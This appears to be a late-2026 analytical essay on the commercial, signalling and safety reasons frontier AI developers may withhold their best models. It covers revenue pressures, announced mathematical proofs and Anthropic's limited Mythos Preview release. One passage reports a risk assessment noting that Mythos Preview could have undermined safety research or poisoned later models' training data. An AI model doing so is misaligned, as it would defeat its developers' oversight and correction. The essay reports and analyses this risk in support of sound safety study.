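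Anthropic has very large costs of this kind. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. If sales stopped growing, the coming year's commitments alone would take all of its revenue. The $895 billion excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in other compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

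Anthropic's revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The loss is not much of a warning by itself, since it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers respond within months when a developer's public models fall behind, as they might if the developer withheld its best model.

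Ball argued that companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and would not build them to serve a hundred approved customers. So these investments also make it hard to keep a model in limited release for long.

But Anthropic could easily pay for a short delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised another $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Losing $12 billion would use about 5% of the total. A long interruption in growth would be far more dangerous, because more than $800 billion of the commitments fall due after the first year.

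OpenAI was in a weaker position in early December. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and around 20% below what it had expected, according to a report described in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). The company expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. It had $130 billion on its balance sheet, but it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. By 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion of the $30 billion it originally wanted, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

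Poor sales of a new model seem to be part of the problem. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, had a 5.9% share of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. So releasing a new model does not by itself keep revenue growing. If OpenAI had an internal model that customers would prefer, it would now be under heavy pressure to sell it.

That pressure may already have changed how OpenAI treats a rival. By December, OpenAI had dropped its plan to stop supplying Cursor, which SpaceX now owns. 虎嗅网 reports the reversal alongside other efforts to win back business customers from Anthropic. OpenAI may have resolved its concerns about SpaceX, but the timing suggests it wanted the sales.

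### Whether shareholders would pay for withholding

Public shareholders could make withholding harder, since they see revenue every quarter and may sell if it disappoints. But the share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so nearly all of its value comes from profits that investors hope for in later years. The $12 billion from the twelve-week example is less than 1% of that valuation, so shareholders would gain if withholding a model for twelve weeks raised the company's long-run value by even 1%.

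As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that it believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Investors had also seen the slower growth and the operating loss before they bought. In early December, the shares were still trading 45% above the offer price. This is fairly good evidence that investors will accept weak quarters in exchange for stronger AI later, although some may just expect sales to pick up.

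Shareholders can't see a model that stays inside the company, so when sales are poor they can't easily tell whether the developer is holding back a far better model or has nothing better to sell. Investors can react strongly when they suspect it has nothing better. The day after the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12%. A developer could reassure investors by announcing the model without releasing it, but they would have to take the developer's word for much of what the model can do.

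Anthropic's shareholders can't force it to release a model either. Its seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and a separate trust appoints most of the board, according to a news report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). But shareholders can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Higher funding costs would matter because Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has ordered.

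OpenAI is still private, but for now it may be under more pressure from investors than Anthropic is. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion, so it can disappoint its investors for a while. OpenAI is halfway through a funding round and needs the money this winter, so it has to show investors growth now. It also hopes to sell shares to the public in 2027, though according to Semafor it was already considering a delay to that sale in June.

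### How long each developer could wait

A simple way to compare developers is by how long each could keep operating if it sold nothing. This is much more extreme than withholding one model, but it shows how much room each has to give up revenue.

Anthropic's cash, credit and share sale come to about $228 billion, enough to cover a little over three years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate of $17.5 billion a quarter. In practice the money would run out much sooner, because those expenses had risen by 65% in one quarter. OpenAI expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027. If it also lost its $50 billion of revenue and saved nothing on serving customers, its $130 billion would last about 17 months.

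| Developer | Main source of money for research | Time it could last without AI sales | What it was doing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and shareholders | Up to three years | Selling Fable 5.2 widely and Mythos 5.2 to approved customers |
| OpenAI | Customers and private investors | About 17 months | Selling GPT-6.2 and trying to raise money |
| Google and Meta | Advertising and other businesses | As long as shareholders allow it | Selling new models |
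| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | As long as investors allow it | Selling nothing |

Google and Meta could wait longer than Anthropic or OpenAI because their other businesses make large profits, but they still can't ignore the cost. Even Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Neither company is waiting. Meta opened a paid API in July, and in late November Google released Neon, a model that has been gaining market share.

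Google's recent releases are a poor guide to what it would do if it had a clear lead in models that do AI research. A company that is trying to catch up can gain a lot by winning customers, and it has little lead to protect by keeping its model internal. With a clear lead, Google could afford to keep its best models for itself in a way that OpenAI could not.

Ilya Sutskever and two partners designed Safe Superintelligence to avoid this pressure when they founded it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The company had one goal, one product and one plan, and would not rush out frequent updates or compete on benchmark rankings, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). In 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, even though it had no revenue and nothing to sell.

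In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia made a large investment in Safe Superintelligence, which expected the deal to increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). So investors will sometimes fund research even when no product is expected soon. But Nvidia is an unusual investor, because it makes the chips that a growing AI developer needs, and the deal gives Safe Superintelligence access to its newest ones.

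The amounts are also small by the standards of the leading developers. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). OpenAI uses up that much cash in about eight weeks. The company's example shows that investors will support a small research group for two years, but not that they would pay $70 billion a year for compute without any sales.

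Even Safe Superintelligence may release a model before it reaches superintelligence, contrary to its plan. In August one investor said the company intended to release its first model that month, and a partner at another of its backers was hinting at a very important release. No launch seems to have followed by early December. If the company does release a model early, an obvious explanation would be that it needs to pay for ten times as much compute.

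### What customers provide besides money

Customers also show a developer what its model is good for. They try it on far more kinds of work than the developer's staff do, and their requests reveal which tasks people want done and where the model fails. The developer can turn those failures into new tests and training tasks.

Outsiders noticed problems with GPT-6.2, for example. Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur who tested it before launch, found it almost unusable for really complex work. Theo Browne, a developer who also tested it, published a long letter of complaint he had sent to OpenAI during testing, though he praised the model's ability to operate a computer. On launch day, Sam Altman said the model was very smart but conceded that the company had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use and work with.

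Since these testers had the model before everyone else, a developer can get this kind of feedback without a general release. A few hundred outside users would probably find most of the serious faults. But they can't show how much millions of other people will pay, or whether customers will leave for a competitor.

Collecting data from customers can also put them off. In his account of Anthropic's difficult third quarter, Mowshowitz mentions problems with how the company retains Fable users' data. And if the model's main purpose is AI research, the best-informed users already work for the developer. Feedback is therefore a rather weak reason to release an automated researcher, though it is a good reason to release a general assistant.

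### When the pressure weakens

A developer feels less pressure to release its best model when its older ones still sell. OpenAI's recent results offer mild support for this. TickerTrends estimates that the company's revenue still grew in the nearly eight weeks to 25 November, but only by 1.9%, a sharp slowdown from September. So the months after a release may matter more for growth than for keeping existing customers. A developer that only needs to keep its present income could therefore wait considerably longer than one that needs growth to pay for its commitments.

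The pressure to release would also weaken if the other leading developers withheld their best models. Customers would have nothing better to switch to, and the six months of high earnings would begin only when a developer released one. But each developer would then have more to gain by going first. In the example, the first to release would have the $26 billion to itself until the others responded, and a rival with a finished model could respond within days. Even if they all preferred to wait, no developer could be confident that the others would.

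Anthropic seems to see a similar problem with slowing down for safety. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus to mean that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but that it thinks the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals would have to apply across the industry.

If every leading developer's research tripled in speed, rivals would match a new model in about two months instead of six. A twelve-week delay would then use up all the time a developer had to earn money from the model before rivals caught up, so it would have to release the model almost immediately or not at all. It might reasonably decide to release only every second or third model and use the others internally to build their successors.

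## Announcing models that are not released

A developer can publicise a model without releasing it. On 8 September 2026, five days after starting to roll out GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. Customers could not use this model, which OpenAI had been training for less than two weeks. OpenAI explained in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that people should know how fast AI was advancing and what the company's next models might be able to do.

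That may be true, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to make the announcement. Investors, recruits and rivals act on what they believe about a developer's next model, and an announcement can change those beliefs months before the model is for sale.

### Signals and early announcements

In economics, a signal is an action that reveals something about a person or firm that others can't observe directly. The standard example, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), is education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree is evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

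The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants people to believe it has a very strong model. Its announcement is credible if

*c*<sub>strong</sub> < *B* < *c*<sub>weak</sub>

where *B* is what the developer gains if people believe it, *c*<sub>strong</sub> is the cost of the announcement to a firm that has such a model, and *c*<sub>weak</sub> is the cost of the same announcement to a firm that doesn't.

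Any firm can say it has a strong unreleased model, whether or not it does. Sam Altman's remark in early September that OpenAI had far more capable models coming soon gave investors little information, because the head of a weaker company could have said the same. This is also true of Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown's prediction, quoted in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in some fields. A proof of a famous open problem is much harder to fake. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes and the other problems it tried used about 300 billion output tokens, worth $15 million at Astra's launch price, and a firm with a weaker model might spend ten times as much without finding a proof.

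Firms also announce products early to influence what customers and competitors do next. Customers may put off buying from a competitor if they expect something better soon, and a competitor may drop a project if it expects to lose. Some firms bluff. In 1968 the computer maker Control Data sued IBM, alleging that IBM had tried to keep customers from buying Control Data's machine by promoting one of its own that it could not yet deliver. A firm that expects to make many more announcements has more to lose from a bluff, since people will remember it when they judge the later ones.

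A developer may also announce a model that it sincerely plans to release, and then not release it. When Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, the model was still in training, but in Meta's tests it already beat several rivals' models on science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta later dropped it, so anyone who had waited for it would have wasted their time, whatever Meta intended.

AI customers have less reason to wait than buyers of 1960s computers did, because they can rent a rival's model today and switch when the announced model is released. An early announcement therefore mostly influences customers who are about to sign a long contract.

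OpenAI's announcement of 1 August 2026 was an ordinary pre-announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the company revealed an internal version of Astra had produced new results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Astra began reaching customers 33 days later, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the model's work on open problems as a selling point.

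### What developers have shown

| Date | Developer and result | How outsiders could check it | When customers got a comparable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI: gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad | Written proofs for experts to read | Not for months |
| 1 August 2026 | OpenAI: ten long-open problems | Machine-checked proofs of all ten | September 2026 |
| 10 August 2026 | Anthropic: progress related to the Riemann hypothesis | Machine-checked proof and a note for experts | Unclear |
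| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | Written and machine-checked proofs | Unclear |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI: 372 open problems | Papers, with machine-checked proofs for 42% | Unclear |
| 20 November 2026 | Anthropic: Riemann hypothesis | Machine-checked proof only | Unclear |
| 2 December 2026 | Google DeepMind: one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Papers, with machine-checked main theorems | A version of Gemini 4 was already public |
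| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI: smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Papers, with a machine-checked main result | Unclear |

OpenAI's olympiad model solved five of the six problems, and three former medallists graded its proofs for the company. Acharya and Delaney wrote in August 2025 that the public would not get the model for months. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, without waiting for OpenAI's release, published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold-medal level on the same problems.

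By 2026 developers were announcing results that no human had found. Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. Claude failed, but it raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work took a day and a half and used about 60 subagents and 31 million output tokens, which would have cost about $1,550 at Fable 5's price.

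The Navier–Stokes proof took far more resources. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once and used about 130 billion output tokens. It finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal version.

OpenAI's October release was much broader. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 problems, of which OpenAI considered 63% fully solved. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a strip where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI attributed the results to an internal frontier model, apparently the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

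Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself with a research version of Claude. The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Two more announcements followed in the first days of December. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), Google DeepMind's agents used an internal version of Gemini 4 and guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano to prove one case of a set of predictions about class groups, which are objects in number theory. OpenAI's model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's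 *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not name the model.

### Why a checked proof is stronger evidence than a score

A developer can report any benchmark score for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't run the test themselves. Even an accurately reported score may overstate the model's ability if some of the answers were in the training data. Benchmarks also become less useful for showing improvement as scores approach 100%. Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions, so a much better model could improve on it by only two percentage points.

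Outsiders can verify a machine-checked proof without access to the model. Most of the proofs in the table are in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Anyone can download the proof and run the check. If nobody had solved the problem before, the model also can't have memorised the answer.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the famous problem. This is easy for some results. The October theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines to state and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library. The Poincaré theorem is the negation of the conjecture, but the check doesn't cover OpenAI's further result that there are infinitely many such spheres.

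An ordinary written proof is a weaker signal because experts must spend time checking it before anyone knows whether it is right. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Within four days of the October release, authors had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. OpenAI's Poincaré papers contain two lines of argument, and only one has a Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison, who helped to develop the mathematics behind the other, joked that "maybe it is nonsense".

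A correct proof also doesn't show how reliable the model is. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it said each had cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The October release did report the success rate, with results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. At that rate, ten results would take about 108 attempts and cost roughly $215,000. A model that succeeded a tenth as often could produce an equally impressive list for about $2 million, which any frontier developer could afford.

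A proof checked in Lean also doesn't show how much people helped. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups, and Alpöge described a long back-and-forth with Claude. Such a proof is therefore strong evidence that a developer and its model can produce a remarkable result together, but weaker evidence that the model could run a research programme by itself. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, whereas much AI research depends on choosing good experiments, which models have been less good at.

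### Investors

If a company with poor sales publishes a mathematical proof that was too hard for any public model to produce, the proof helps investors judge whether the company has a better model in reserve. If they believe it does, they may accept a weak quarter or pay more for shares.

Even a small effect on the share price can be worth a lot. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, so a 1% higher price would have brought in another $810 million. That is about what OpenAI seems to have earned from four weeks of additional sales after launching Astra.

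Anthropic did not use the Riemann proof this way, although it had the chance. An announcement designed to raise money would have come before the share sale, but Alpöge published his note on 20 November, the day after the shares began trading. The company had known of the result since at least four days before the sale. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge had asked Dario Amodei about announcing it on the previous Sunday night. US securities rules restrict what companies may say before selling shares, which might explain why Anthropic waited. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), acknowledged that people could view it cynically.

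OpenAI's experience suggests that such announcements don't help much when investors are worried about revenue. It announced the Navier–Stokes proof in September and hundreds more results in October, yet its funding round was still well short of its target in early November. The round might have gone worse without these results, but they were about as strong a signal of research ability as a company could send, and many investors apparently still wanted to see sales.

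### Recruits and the people already there

Researchers choosing an employer will want to work with the best model. If a developer withholds its best model, taking a job there may be the only way to use it. Withholding can therefore help with recruitment, as long as candidates know the model is better than the ones they can already use. Researchers can judge a proof better than most investors can, and many have friends at the company who can tell them whether the model is as good as it looks.

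An unreleased model does less to attract job candidates if employees can't use it freely either. OpenAI restricted its staff's use of Astra in August. Acharya and Delaney warn that strict security, such as keeping computers on isolated networks, could make it harder to recruit talented people used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

Researchers also want credit, which secrecy makes harder to get. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that technology companies spent about a decade luring academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT came out, the leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and some employees had to stop publishing altogether. Anthropic still published its safety research but, for competitive reasons, held back findings about capabilities.

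Albergotti does not report that anyone resigned over this, but in April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that tighter rules on publication had contributed to some departures from Google DeepMind. Secrecy may also make staff more expensive. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. If AI researchers have similar preferences, a developer that forbids publication has to pay them more.

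Frontier developers have kept growing for years while becoming more secretive, and Safe Superintelligence has recruited staff without releasing anything. Secrecy probably loses developers some people and some money, but it doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle yet. There is little evidence that announcements attract recruits, and no developer seems to have published figures on job applications before and after a big result.

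Announcements may matter more for keeping people than for attracting them. Alpöge said publicly that he "just could not live" if he waited longer. A company that had forbidden him to publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have risked losing him. Anthropic let him announce it on his own website and in his own name, which gave him credit for the proof without giving anyone access to the model. OpenAI attributed its Poincaré papers to the model, which leaves less credit for individual researchers, though the people who trained it can take some pride in the result.

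An announcement can also put researchers off. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over credit, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen their work before it was public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely use frontier developers' tools for unpublished discoveries. A mathematician who decides that using these tools isn't safe is unlikely to apply for a job at OpenAI.

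### Rivals

An announcement shows rivals how far behind they are and which goals are within reach. They may give up in response, but leading developers have more often tried harder.

OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes result shows how little information a rival needs. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set their new model to work on all those still open. OpenAI later learned that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity but not Navier–Stokes itself. This partly mistaken rumour about a rival's employee prompted OpenAI to produce one of the most famous results of the year within five days.

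The other announcements also look like a contest. In late July Anthropic published cryptographic weaknesses it had found with Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced its ten proofs a few days later, and Anthropic followed with its work on the Riemann hypothesis on 10 August. These announcements may have led some smaller companies not to compete, but outsiders would rarely know about such decisions.

Developers can limit what rivals learn by publishing results without explaining how they trained the model. OpenAI's October release included prompts for only ten of the 372 problems, along with what Leech and colleagues describe as compressed summaries of the model's attempts at those ten. Rivals can learn much less from this than from a released model.

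Officials also read these announcements. Acharya and Delaney complained in 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind" about the models inside AI companies. A developer that announces a model far better than any for sale gives officials some of the information they lack, and a reason to ask what else the model can do.

### The mathematicians' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, objected to this kind of contest in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal, and that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as a benchmark.

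The economics of signalling supports their complaint. Investors have heard of the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof impresses them whether or not anybody understands it. A company would gain less from an explanation of a little-known problem, even if it taught mathematicians more. Alpöge's formal proof has already worked as a signal, but most of the work of understanding it remains. He released only the Lean version and admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, called the result monumental but expected that people would find simpler ways to prove it.

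Some mathematicians reacted more favorably. Morrison was delighted that the Poincaré papers built on methods from earlier joint work, and invited others to use their own AIs to work on the missing Lean proof. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, liked how Alpöge described working with Claude because it made the AI seem more like a tool.

OpenAI responded to some of the criticism. Before the October release it consulted an independent group of advisers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. It also promised to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI, and to provide better citations and explanations in future papers. But it published hundreds of results on one day, a "deluge" that bewildered mathematicians, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If mathematicians come to see such releases as vandalism, announcements could drive away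 some of the recruits they are supposed to attract.

### What announcements do to the case for withholding

Announcements make it easier to withhold a model because they provide some of the benefits of a release at very little cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the compute for each October result cost $100 to $1,000. Even if OpenAI spent that much on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be at most $4 million. In return, OpenAI got worldwide attention and strong evidence of what its research could do, while rivals still couldn't use the model.

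But an announcement brings in no sales, and a theorem can't replace the revenue that OpenAI seems to have gained by launching Astra. OpenAI needs customers too much to substitute announcements for releases. The developers best able to do so are those funded by investors, such as Safe Superintelligence, or by profits from other businesses, such as Google.

A public result also creates pressure to release the model. In October OpenAI wrote that it was working to "responsibly release" the model behind its mathematical results, and customers can hold it to that. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*), but it is unclear whether this was the same model. If it was, customers waited ten weeks for it after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Otherwise, OpenAI had gone nearly three months without selling a model it had publicly described as far better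 than its best product.

The longer a developer waits to release a model it has announced, the less the announcement does to show that the developer is ahead. A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was remarkable in July 2025, but by the end of November anyone could download a model that matched it. A developer that wanted to keep its best models internal for years would have to keep announcing new results to convince people that it was still ahead, and each announcement would give its rivals another result to try to match.

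## Safety as a reason to withhold

A developer may keep a model internal because it thinks releasing the model would be dangerous. Customers could misuse the model, or the model could do harmful things nobody asked for. Developers gave both reasons in 2026, and critics suspected that they sometimes used safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

### Misuse and unreliable behaviour

The argument about misuse is clearest for hacking. A model that finds security flaws is as useful to criminals as it is to the people who have to fix those flaws, and fixing them takes time. If defenders get the model first, they can repair the worst flaws before attackers find them. This head start lasts only until somebody else releases an equally good model. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within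 6 to 12 months. The danger of misuse is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a much weaker reason to withhold a model permanently.

Developers might also withhold a model because it behaves unreliably. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher who resigned from Anthropic said developers had no dependable way to align their models, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If a developer releases an unreliable model, millions of people may run it on systems that the developer can't monitor.

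But an unreliable model can also do harm inside the company. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, including undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic rated the risk as very low, partly because it did not believe the model had dangerous goals. A developer less sure of this would have reason to restrict its own use of the model as well as its customers'.

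### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model.

On 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The software's maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real.

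Anthropic gave access for defensive security work to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $125 per million output tokens. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

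The company's staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, often as an agent working by itself. They had it for 15 weeks before general customers got Fable 5.

Anthropic limited the release because of the model's hacking skills. Its written safety policy did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card, and the company judged that catastrophic risks remained low. Outsiders therefore can't use the policy to check whether Anthropic applied its rules consistently.

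### What critics said about the motive

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, compared Anthropic's warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, though he noted that the wolf does come in the story. He supported using Mythos Preview to fix bugs, but thought that restricting access also eased the compute shortage and helped Anthropic keep its prices high and prevent distillation. He argued that if open-weight models improve more slowly, other companies have less use for chips, and Anthropic can buy them more cheaply. The website AIChief said that selective access also helps developers make their products for large companies stand out.

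Other observers found the security explanation convincing. Willison thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz contrasted the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had a general worry about what the model might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic could point to particular flaws that attackers might exploit. Thompson himself later accepted that the cautious rollout was justified, in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*.

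Exclusive use of Mythos Preview for research was probably not valuable enough to explain the decision either, because Anthropic concluded that the model could not double the pace of AI progress.

The suspicion grew when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. The model's filters for risky questions about hacking and biology also caught some requests about distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who wrote that the model's hidden limits on frontier AI development strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

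Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research. Making the limits visible did not answer this objection. If it is dangerous for AI to speed up AI research, it is dangerous at Anthropic too. Anthropic could reply that it is more careful than its rivals, but every developer can say this about itself.

### The debate in November 2026

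By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were asking whether their companies should release any more frontier models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely.

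One proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some people wanted to go further and stop training new models, while others thought the safety problems could be fixed. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), in its account of the Axios report, describes another option: the companies could sell narrower products for business, science and other fields without giving customers the model's full power.

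Selling narrower products is very close to the strategy Big Technology recommended for commercial reasons. Employees worried that the model is dangerous could support it, as could executives concerned about competitors.

Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not report how many favoured each proposal, so her article is better evidence that the debate exists than of which side is winning. Their views still deserve some weight, because many of them know the models well and any who own shares could lose money if their company stopped releasing its best models.

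An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. It had already delayed a recent model's pretraining, the first stage of training, to improve security.

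Anthropic's answer is convincing about unreliable models but less so about misuse, because criminals can't use a model that stays inside the company unless they steal it.

### How to tell the motives apart

A developer worried about safety may withhold its model, and so may one that wants to keep it from rivals. The decision to withhold therefore reveals very little about the motive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

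odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(*E* | safety) / *P*(*E* | secrecy)

Here *P*(*E* | safety) is the probability of seeing evidence *E* if the motive is safety, and *P*(*E* | secrecy) is the probability if the motive is commercial secrecy. If both motives make withholding equally likely, seeing a developer withhold a model doesn't change the odds. Suppose 60% of developers with a safety motive would also restrict their own staff's use of the model, compared with 10% of those with a commercial motive. An observer who began with even odds should favour safety by 6 to 1 after seeing such a restriction. Since a company can have both motives, these are best read as the odds that safety mattered more.

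Outsiders can also get a company's stated reason wrong. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gave safety concerns as the reason for not releasing Model 2, which Anthropic had described only as an exploratory model.

What a developer does besides withholding is better evidence:

| Evidence | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Model 2 |
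|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internal use | One-day review, then heavy use | Only in higher-security environments | Heavy use |
| Access for outside testers or defenders | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers | Unclear |
| Slower training or development | None announced | Development slowed | No general slowdown |
| Release once safeguards exist | Fable 5, nine weeks after the announcement | 27 days after OpenAI's first warning | No plans in August |

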